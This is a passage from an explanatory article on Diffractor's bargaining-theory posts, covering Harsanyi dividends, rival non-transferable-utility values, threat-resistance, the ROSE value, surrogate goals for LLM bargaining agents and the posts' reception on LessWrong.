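where the sum runs over every coalition R that contains i and is smaller than S and inside it. Diffractor's theorem is that a set of strategies satisfies one list of conditions if and only if it satisfies the other.

### Why the two are the same

Diffractor proves the theorem with several pages of sums over factorials and admits to not understanding why the fallback payoff has this form. Harsanyi's idea of dividends explains the formula and shortens the proof.

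A player's dividend from a coalition is the part of their payoff there that no smaller coalition has already provided. Suppose Ann gets u(A) on her own, u(AB) with Ben and u(AC) with Cat. Her dividend from working alone is u(A), from the pair with Ben it is u(AB) − u(A), and from the pair with Cat it is u(AC) − u(A). When all three negotiate, these dividends add up to

u(AB) + u(AC) − u(A)

This is Ann's fallback payoff in Harsanyi's formula. Adding her payoffs from the two pairs counts twice what she can get alone, so the formula subtracts it once. Larger coalitions have more overlaps to correct, so the signs alternate. The fallback payoff tᵢ(S) is the total of player i's dividends from smaller coalitions, and uᵢ(S) − tᵢ(S) is the new dividend from S. Under Harsanyi's fourth condition, every member of a coalition therefore gets the same dividend from it, measured in curnits.

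In the factory, nobody produces anything alone, so the individual dividends are 0. Each owner–worker pair produces 1 and splits it equally. All three together produce 2, which the two pairs already account for, so the trio's dividend is 0. The owner gets 1/2 from each of two pairs and each worker gets 1/2 from one, which gives the Shapley values of 1, 0.5 and 0.5.

Harsanyi's condition implies Diffractor's, because equal dividends always lead to the Shapley value. Let d(R) be the total dividend from coalition R, in curnits. The curnits of any coalition S are then the sum of d(R) over all the coalitions within S, as if each R ran a separate project that earned d(R). Under Shapley's axioms, outsiders get nothing from R's project, and its members, who are interchangeable, get d(R)/|R| each. Shares from separate projects add up, so a player's Shapley value is the sum of d(R)/|R| over the coalitions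 they belong to, which is also what equal dividends give them.

For the converse, suppose every coalition divides its curnits by the Shapley formula. A player working alone gets their whole dividend. If every coalition smaller than S splits its dividend equally, subtracting a player's shares of those dividends from their payoff in S leaves d(S)/|S|, which is the same for every member. By induction on coalition size, every coalition splits its dividend equally among its members.

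Hart (1994), in *The Harsanyi Value*, defines the solution by equal weighted dividends. He also describes it as both utilitarian and egalitarian at the same weights, because it maximises the weighted sum of utilities and gives the members of each coalition equal weighted dividends.

### Does a solution exist?

Diffractor relies on Harsanyi's 1963 existence proof, which makes three assumptions. The set of possible utilities must be closed and bounded, which rules out unlimited money. It must have as many dimensions as there are players. The Pareto frontier must also be smooth, so that every point has only one set of weights. A game with finitely many strategies always has a frontier with corners, so the smoothness assumption excludes most textbook games. Harsanyi remarked that one can treat such a game as the limit of games whose frontiers have slightly rounded corners, and Diffractor thinks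 a similar argument would remove the assumption about dimensions, but neither worked out the details.

A bigger problem is that Diffractor's third condition can conflict with the fourth. An example in Ju and Vidal-Puga's slides *Decentralized multilateral bargaining* shows how. Player 1 has coffee beans, player 2 has water and player 3 has sugar. Player 1 likes coffee better with sugar. Without sugar, players 1 and 2 can reach any payoffs with 2x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1. All three together can reach any payoffs with x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≤ 1, and no other coalition can produce anything. Assume payoffs can't be negative.

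The whole group can trade utility one for one, so the natural weights are all 1. At these weights, players 1 and 2 maximise their joint total by giving everything to player 2, but equal dividends require 1/3 each. The pair can satisfy both conditions only if player 1's weight is twice player 2's. But then the whole group would give player 2 nothing, and equal dividends would leave player 3 with a negative payoff. Diffractor's conditions, taken literally, therefore have no solution in this game.

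Hart's definition requires only the whole group to maximise the weighted sum. A smaller coalition just has to reach its own frontier with equal weighted dividends. Players 1 and 2 would then get 1/3 each on their own, and the three players together would get (4/9, 4/9, 1/9). Diffractor's theorem still holds, because the argument from dividends uses only the fourth condition. The special cases also hold, because with two players no smaller coalition has anything to divide, and players with money can maximise a total and then split it however they like.

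Kohlberg and Neyman (2015), in *The Cooperative Solution of Stochastic Games*, define a related solution that accounts for threats. They prove that this solution exists without transferable utility and is unique when utility is transferable.

### Can there be more than one?

According to Harsanyi, the solution is unique in bargaining games, games with transferable utility and all two-player games, but not always in other games. Diffractor could not find a game with several solutions, even in the paper Harsanyi cited as having an example, and suspected that nobody had ever checked.

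In *Single NTU-value solutions*, Calvo (2004) calls non-uniqueness a well-known problem and gives an example in which two creditors each claim 75 from an estate of 100. Either would collect 75 by suing alone. If both sue, they can get 50 each, or one can get 75 and the other nothing, or they can agree on a lottery. Calvo finds three solutions: (50, 50), (56.25, 37.5) and (37.5, 56.25). He computes them for a rival to Harsanyi's solution, but the two have the same conditions when there are only two players.

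This doesn't contradict Harsanyi's remark about two players, because the creditors' fallback payoffs of 75 each can't both happen. When two players threaten each other, their fallback is the result of strategies they could carry out together. With three players, the fallbacks are sums of promises from overlapping coalitions, which may be impossible to keep all at once.

Adding a third player to Calvo's example produces the kind of game Diffractor was looking for. Two bands want to use a hall. A band that has the hall to itself gets 1, and if the bands share it, each gets 2/3. The owner gets 1 either way. Nobody gets anything unless the owner and at least one band cooperate. Players can throw utility away, as is usual in this literature.

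On Hart's definition, this game has at least three solutions. In one, the bands share the hall and the payoffs are (2/3, 2/3, 1), with weights (1, 1, 5/3). In another, the weights are (2, 1, 5/2). The first band and the owner then each get a dividend of 2 curnits from their deal, the second band and the owner each get 1 from theirs, and all three get −1/2 from the trio. The first band ends up with 1.5 curnits, the second with 0.5 and the owner with 2.5, so their utilities are (3/4, 1/2, 1). They can reach these utilities by giving the first band sole use of the hall with probability 1/4 and otherwise sharing it. The third solution is the same as the second, with the bands swapped.

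This is a serious gap in a theory of chaa, because each band will argue for the solution that favours it and the theory gives no reason to choose one solution over another. In this game symmetry would favour sharing, but symmetry can't settle the choice in games without interchangeable players.

### The rivals

Diffractor concludes that there is "one good notion of equilibria", but other solutions also reduce to Nash's solution and Shapley's value. In the survey *Advances in Value Theory*, Hart (1990) treats reducing to both as a minimum requirement for any value without transferable utility, along with independence from each player's choice of utility scale.

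Shapley proposed such a value in 1969. In Ju and Vidal-Puga's description, one gives the players money at some exchange rates, computes the Shapley value, and accepts the result if it is feasible. This is almost the same as Diffractor's recipe for a CoCo equilibrium, except for the threats. Diffractor's simplest version for many players, which applies the n-player CoCo value at the prices on the frontier, is therefore closer to Shapley's solution than to Harsanyi's. It becomes Harsanyi's only if every coalition must also divide its gains in the same way.

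Michael Maschler and Guillermo Owen proposed a third solution, the consistent value. It averages marginal contributions over all the orders in which the players could arrive, and each newcomer takes whatever the others' payoffs leave available. Hart (2004), in *A comparison of non-transferable utility values*, compares all three in a single example. They also differ in the coffee game:

| Value | Beans | Water | Sugar |
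|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley (1969) | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 |
| Harsanyi | 0.444 | 0.444 | 0.111 |
| Maschler–Owen | 0.417 | 0.500 | 0.083 |

Shapley's value gives nothing to the owner of the sugar. When everyone's utility has equal weight, the other two can reach a total of 1 by giving everything to the owner of the water, and sugar doesn't raise that total. But sugar reduces how much utility must be given up to satisfy the owner of the beans, so both of the other values give the owner of the sugar something.

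*A Comparison of NTU Values in a Cooperative Game with Incomplete Information* (Salamanca, 2018) gives an example with a larger difference. Only one pair of players can work together. If players 1 and 2 do, they get 48 each. In one version, player 3 can offer either of them only 22 and would keep 74. If the players agree before anyone has private information, Shapley's value gives all three 32, because every pair has a total of 96. Harsanyi's gives players 1 and 2 about 40.7 each and player 3 about 14.7. As player 3's offer shrinks towards nothing, Harsanyi's value approaches (48, 48, 0), while Shapley's stays at 32 each. Harsanyi's answer is more sensible, since players 1 and 2 have little reason to work with player 3, who has no way to compensate them.

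Alvin Roth and Wayne Shafer published similar objections to Shapley's value in 1980. Hart (1985), in *Nontransferable Utility Games and Markets*, computed Harsanyi's solution for their examples and found that the difficulties disappeared. But in large markets, Harsanyi's solution can fail to include the competitive equilibrium. Hart and Mas-Colell (1996), in *Harsanyi Values of Large Economies*, constructed an economy where this happens even though the equilibrium is unique. Economists usually expect a value to agree with competitive equilibrium when no individual trader matters much, and Hart's survey suggests that Shapley's value may suit large games better.

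Models of the bargaining process support other solutions. In Hart and Mas-Colell's *Bargaining and value* (1996), a randomly chosen player proposes a division. If anyone refuses, the players usually try again, but there is a small chance that the proposer drops out and the rest carry on alone. As this chance shrinks, the outcome approaches Nash's solution in pure bargaining, the Shapley value when there is money, and the Maschler–Owen value in general. Hart and Mas-Colell also prove that, within a certain class of variations on this procedure, any that leads to the Shapley value when there is money must lead to the Maschler–Owen value in general. This unification is as broad as Diffractor's but leads to a different solution.

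Procedures outside this class can lead to other solutions, however. De Clippel (2002), in *The Procedural Value*, makes a small change that takes his procedure outside the class. It still gives the Shapley value when there is money, but with two players it gives one of Raiffa's solutions instead of Nash's. Ju and Vidal-Puga have a procedure that leads to Shapley's 1969 value, and they list finding one for Harsanyi's as an open question.

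Even the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution can be part of a unification. In Calvo's model, if ordinary negotiations fail, a random player makes a final offer and leaves with nothing if anyone refuses. When the players have money, these final offers already divide everything and give the Shapley value on average, so it doesn't matter how the earlier negotiations work. Without money, the earlier negotiations do matter, and Calvo varies how they work to extend both the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions, with gains measured from the average result of the final offers.

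Most of these comparisons also leave out threats. They describe a game by what each coalition can achieve for itself, and even Harsanyi's solution usually appears in this form, without the stage in which coalitions choose how to hurt each other. Hart and Mas-Colell (2010), in *Bargaining and Cooperation in Strategic Form Games*, model players who commit to threats and show that, without transferable utility, describing a game this way may be inadequate even for ordinary exchange economies. The coffee game and Salamanca's example can help decide how a coalition should share its gains, but they don't test Harsanyi's treatment of threats because outsiders in them can't hurt anyone.

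## Does the solution reward threats? The objection, the repairs and the reception

Suppose Alice owns a button that costs her nothing to press and costs Bob $1,000. Nobody gains if she presses it, so the best joint total is 0. But in the contest used to calculate the CoCo value, she presses it and finishes $1,000 ahead. The CoCo value gives her half of that lead, so Bob owes her $500 for not pressing the button.

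Diffractor raises this objection at the end of part two, and asks readers to spend a timed minute imagining what such contests of threats would mean for humanity. Nobody carries out the threats, but they affect everyone's payoffs, so anyone who expects others to use the rule has a reason to invent nastier ways of hurting them. Diffractor calls it a "terrible idea" to adopt such a rule automatically.

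The rule also encourages waste. If the button costs $400 to build, Alice makes a $100 profit by building it. If Bob builds one too, the threats cancel, neither pays the other, and each is $400 poorer. Bargaining before anyone builds anything would prevent the waste but not the payment. If only Alice knows how to make the button, she can threaten to build and press it, which would put her $600 ahead of Bob, so he would pay her $300 even though she hasn't built it.

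Kohlberg and Neyman give a milder example. Player 1 chooses the row and player 2 the column.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1, 5 | 2, 4 |
| **Bottom** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Player 1 does better with top whatever player 2 does, and player 2 then prefers left. So without an agreement they get (1, 5), which already has the best possible total. But in the contest player 1 plays bottom, because bottom guarantees a tie while top always leaves player 1 behind. The CoCo value is therefore (3, 3). Player 2 transfers 2 to player 1 to prevent an outcome that would hurt player 1 as well.

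In a variant of the game, bottom–left pays (−1, 0), so player 2 can make the threat cost player 1 a dollar by choosing left. The result becomes (2.5, 3.5), so the dollar cost reduces player 1's reward by only 50 cents. Kohlberg and Neyman accept these results. They grant that the bottom row would not be a credible threat under pure competition, but argue that player 2 can't ignore it in a cooperative process.

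Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, doubted that there was a real problem. She argued that the solution seems ugly because of people's empathy and morality, and that neither reaction shows the ideal is wrong. Empathy is part of people's utility functions, so it already makes the imagined fights less brutal. Morality reflects bargains that people have already struck, and thinking about threats feels like discarding those bargains and starting again, which nobody wants. This is a good answer to the disgust, but it doesn't remove the incentive to build the button, and empathy doesn't help against Diffractor's aliens, who may have none.

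### The axiom Diffractor gives up

Any rule other than the CoCo value must break at least one of Kalai and Kalai's six axioms. In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, Diffractor rejects monotonicity in actions, the axiom that an extra option can't lower its owner's value. The counterexample is a game of Chicken in which your car has no steering wheel, so a sensible opponent swerves and you do well. If someone then fits a wheel, your opponent can demand that you swerve some of the time, so the new option leaves you worse off.

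The axiom matters at the step where the uniqueness proof leaves a player with only their best contest strategy. Alice would then have to press the button unless she and Bob reached an agreement. Bob might reasonably pay a lot to avoid a danger that she can't control. The axiom requires that she get at least as much when she is free not to press the button, and Diffractor sees no reason why Bob should agree to that.

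One reader replied using updateless decision theory. An updateless agent chooses a policy in advance and judges it by its overall results. One such policy is to drive straight whenever talks fail, which has the same effect as having no steering wheel. If the opponent foresees this and makes a deal, the policy does the agent no harm. An updateless agent therefore rejects the argument that a threat isn't credible because its maker wouldn't want to carry it out later.

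But the updateless reasoning that supports the $500 demand also supports Bob's refusal, since he can adopt a policy of never paying. In a comment on another LessWrong post, *how to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, a reader observes that targets and threateners face much the same choice, because each gains by committing to a strategy that ignores the other's. If both do so, both end up worse off.

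### A fallback that both players would stand by

Diffractor's first repair changes the disagreement point. In Kohlberg and Neyman's game, player 1 names the bottom row only because player 2 is expected to pay. If talks broke down, player 1 would regret the choice. Diffractor therefore requires the disagreement point to be a correlated equilibrium, in which each player gets an instruction from a shared random signal, like a traffic light, and neither can gain by disobeying if the other obeys. The players then equally split any gain over the disagreement point. In both of Kohlberg and Neyman's games this gives (1, 5), because player 1 would always disobey an instruction to play bottom.

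A Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium in which the players' moves are independent. Diffractor prefers the broader class because any mixture of two correlated equilibria is also one, and because computers can find them quickly, while Nash equilibria are hard to compute.

However, most games have many correlated equilibria, so the players have to bargain over which one to use as the fallback. Suppose that in Chicken both drivers get 6 if they both swerve and 0 if they crash. If only one swerves, that driver gets 2 and the other gets 7. If the fallback is that player 1 goes straight and player 2 swerves, they gain 3 in total by both swerving instead. Split equally, this gives final payoffs of (8.5, 3.5). With the roles reversed, the payoffs are (3.5, 8.5). One reader suggested bargaining over the fallback in rounds, hoping that the range of possible fallbacks would shrink until further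 haggling wasn't worth the effort.

The repair doesn't even settle the case of the $1,000 button. Pressing it costs Alice nothing, so once talks have failed, pressing and not pressing are both equilibria. If pressing cost her a cent, she wouldn't press it and Bob would owe her nothing, but if pressing were worth a cent to her, it would be the only equilibrium and Bob would owe her about $500. A rule is hard to defend if a two-cent change moves the payment that much, and Diffractor's next proposal avoids such jumps.

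### The ROSE value

Diffractor introduced ROSE ("random-order surplus extraction") later in 2022, first for two players who can pay each other. A hypothetical coin toss decides who leads.

The leader commits to a strategy and assumes that the follower will simply do what is best for the follower. The leader then offers the follower a cent more than that would earn, in return for the response with the highest joint total. If player 1 leads with strategy ν, which may be randomised, this brings in

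S₁(ν) = max E[U₁ + U₂] − max E[U₂]

where each maximum is over player 2's responses to ν. The largest value of S₁(ν) is player 1's extractable surplus, e₁. The follower now makes an offer in return. If the leader joins in the plan with the best joint total, s, the leader gets e₁ plus a cent, and the follower keeps the rest. Ignoring the cents and averaging over the coin toss gives

ROSE₁ = (s + e₁ − e₂) / 2

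ROSE₂ = (s + e₂ − e₁) / 2

This is the CoCo formula with a different contest, in which the players compete over how much surplus they can extract instead of who finishes ahead. The button doesn't help Alice. Pressing it lowers both the best total and Bob's best payoff by $1,000, so the difference between them stays the same.

| Game | s | e₁ | e₂ | ROSE value | CoCo value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
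| $1,000 button (Alice, Bob) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 500, −500 |
| Kohlberg–Neyman, free threat | 6 | 1 | 5 | 1, 5 | 3, 3 |
| Kohlberg–Neyman, costly threat | 6 | 1 | 5 | 1, 5 | 2.5, 3.5 |
| Hot-dog sellers (Bob, Alice) | 250 | 100 | 200 | 75, 175 | 100, 150 |

The sellers' payoffs change because their contest also contained a free threat. When Alice is at the beach, Bob earns 50 wherever he goes, so joining her there reduces her payoff by 100 without changing his. If Alice leads, she takes the beach and Bob gets 50. If Bob leads, he takes the beach and can extract 100, so his average is 75.

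In one special case, Diffractor proves that no other rule will do. Bob chooses what happens, and Alice can only pay him. Let m be the most Bob can earn by suiting himself. The ROSE value gives him m and leaves Alice s − m. The proof has four steps:

1. Give Bob an invented option that pays exactly these amounts, along with those of his real options that give Alice at least s − m. Bob can guarantee himself m and Alice can't get less than s − m. These add up to the best total, so any rule that respects maximin values must choose them.
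2. Let Bob destroy as much of either player's utility as he likes. A threat-resistant rule ignores this.
3. Add the rest of his real options. They pay Bob at most m and Alice less than s − m, so he could already produce the same results by destroying utility, and nothing changes.
4. Remove the invented option and the power to destroy. Bob has lost options, so by monotonicity he can't get more than m. He can still earn m alone, so he can't get less either. Alice gets the rest, because the rule wastes nothing.

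Diffractor keeps monotonicity for Bob here because Alice's only move is to pay him. A similar proof covers games in which both players can act, but Diffractor finds its axioms less obvious and isn't satisfied with it.

One reader pointed out an awkward consequence for a baker who can either give Alice a finished loaf or bin it. The loaf is worth nothing to him, so binning it would make her worse off without hurting him, and the ROSE value therefore awards him one cent. The reader asked how an honest baker could make a profit, and imagined a phone call before the baking, when the ingredients would still cost him $1 and Alice could commit to paying $1.01. This would cover his costs but leave him only a cent of profit.

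The answer depends on what moves the baker has. Suppose he can hold out for a price, and a sale happens only if he and Alice name the same price. Whoever leads can then demand the whole gain, and because a coin toss decides who leads, each gets half of it on average. By the same reasoning, the street vendor's burrito still sells for $8.

### More players, and games without money

Diffractor first tried to extend the ROSE value to larger groups as Harsanyi had extended Nash's solution, by treating coalitions as single players and applying the Shapley formula. This fails in an example where a bomb in a shared house will explode unless someone pays it a dollar. The bomb counts as a player. If it explodes, it and the housemates all get 0. If it doesn't, the bomb gets −1 and the housemates get much more than 0.

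The bomb can guarantee itself 0 by exploding, but the formula gives it less. Whichever team includes the bomb has to provide the dollar, so the bomb makes the team it joins a dollar worse off unless it arrives first or last, in which case its contribution is 0. With nine housemates, its value is −0.8, so it would reject the deal and explode.

Diffractor's final definition ranks all the players by initiative, from 1 to n, and no longer treats coalitions as single players. Let μ be the strategies to which the players ranked above b have committed, and let V(a:b | μ) be what players a to b can then get together. If b is the last player,

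V(a:n | μ) = max E[Uₐ + … + Uₙ]

and otherwise

V(a:b | μ) = max [ V(a:b+1 | μ, ν) − V(b+1:b+1 | μ, ν) ]

where each maximum is over player b's own strategy ν. The subtracted term is what the group must pay to recruit the next player. Player b receives the largest possible V(1:b) minus the largest possible V(1:b−1), with the second term set to 0 for player 1. The ROSE value averages these payoffs over all rankings. Diffractor proves that it gives every player at least their maximin value, so nobody, including the bomb, does better by walking out.

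For games without money, Diffractor again uses importance weights as prices. In a two-player bargaining game, let m₁ and m₂ be the players' maxima, as in Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution. A ROSE point is a point on the Pareto frontier where

a₁(m₁ − u₁) = a₂(m₂ − u₂)

So both players give up equal amounts from their maxima, measured in curnits. Nash's solution equalises their gains over the disagreement point instead.

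On the curve y = 1 − x², the ROSE point is (0.667, 0.556). If player 2's disagreement utility falls from 0 to −1, Nash's solution moves from (0.577, 0.667) to (0.816, 0.333), so player 1 benefits from player 2's weaker position. The ROSE point stays where it is, because no available agreement gives player 2 less than 0 and neither player's maximum changes. In Diffractor's example, disagreement suddenly means that sharks eat you, and you should keep the old deal unless your freedom to walk away was what limited the other side's demands.

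Every ROSE point is also at least as good for both players as tossing a coin to decide who gets their favourite acceptable outcome. On the curve, the toss is worth 0.5 to each player, so after the change Nash's solution leaves player 2 worse off than the toss would.

However, a bargaining game can have several ROSE points. The kite with its tip at (3/4, 3/4) has three: (0.5, 0.833), (0.75, 0.75) and (0.833, 0.5). Diffractor suggests that the players bargain again over which to choose, with each guaranteed at least the payoff from their worst ROSE point. In the kite, both players start the second round with a guaranteed 0.5 and bargain over a copy of the kite a third of the size. The guarantee rises to 0.667 after that round and 0.722 after the next, and approaches 0.75 with further rounds.

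Diffractor hasn't proved that this works in general, and one reader objected that a stubborn player could still threaten everything over the last sliver. It is also unclear whether every game without money has a ROSE solution, because the ROSE value fails one condition of the general existence theorem that Diffractor proved for solutions of this kind.

### Threats with a condition attached

The ROSE value is immune to harm that falls on Bob whatever he does, but not to a threat that spares him if he gives in. Suppose Bob can work a field and gain 10, or leave it to Alice, who would gain 4. He works it and owes her nothing. Then Alice learns to lay traps that would make Bob lose 100 if he worked the field but wouldn't affect her.

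If Alice leads, she lays the traps. Bob's best response is to stay away and get 0, so she can extract 4. If Bob leads, she gets nothing. The ROSE value is therefore 2 for Alice and 8 for Bob, compared with CoCo values of 7 and 3. Deadlier traps wouldn't raise her share, because a leader can never extract more than the best payoff she could reach without being paid. Diffractor concludes that the ROSE value still rewards such threats, but in proportion to what the threatener stands to gain from them, not to the damage they would do.

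One reader questioned whether a good rule should resist these threats. If you can break into my house and steal my gold, my ability to defend it also works by making one of your options much worse. Similarly, Alice's traps in the field are extortion if Bob owns it, but they protect her property if she does. The payoffs are the same in both cases, so a rule based only on payoffs can't treat them differently.

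If both players become skilled at conditional threats, Diffractor expects the result to approach a coin toss over who wins outright. In a later comment, Diffractor described a new candidate that provably avoids the problem but still needed a lot of work.

Surrogate goals address a different danger, that someone carries out a threat after bargaining fails. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) give the example of Alice threatening to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business. Bob instructs his AI agent to care as much about Alice burning $100 as about the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of success, and if the agent refuses and she burns it, Bob isn't harmed. The surrogate goal doesn't reduce what Alice can extort, and it works only if she believes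 the agent really cares about her burning the money.

Oesterheld and colleagues tested four ways of giving language models such a goal, using 101 scenarios. The most reliable used one prompt to detect the substitute threat, another to translate it into the ordinary one and a third to respond to the translated version. Fine-tuning matched the model's usual responses about as well but had more side effects. Both methods did much better than simply telling the model about the goal.

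Surrogate goals are a kind of safe Pareto improvement, a change to how agents bargain that leaves no side worse off, however the bargaining would have gone. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) studies such changes for AI systems that can base their decisions on each other's inner workings. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (2026) continues the research on where these improvements apply.

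### Reception

LessWrong's moderators curated part one, selecting it for a wider readership. The moderator announcing this praised the clear explanations and the beauty of the results, but didn't expect to use them soon. The moderator also compared the post to a hunt for the "true name" of fairness, although the post had coined the word "chaa" to keep fairness out of the discussion. Finally, the moderator repeated Kosoy's point and asked for work on bargaining between people who already have agreements in place.

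According to *Voting Results for the 2022 Review*, the post on the ROSE value came 21st in LessWrong's annual vote. Of the 5,330 posts published that year, 161 received a positive score. Neither part of "Unifying Bargaining Notions" is in the results, but this doesn't necessarily mean that readers thought less of them, because posts needed early votes and at least one written review to reach the final vote.

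One reviewer became interested in the ROSE value while wondering how superintelligences that merge their values would decide how much weight each side gets. Another reader saw little connection between the ROSE value and decision theory, and saw it instead as an answer to two other questions: what norm a community could adopt without creating perverse incentives, and what division strangers might both settle on without discussing it first.
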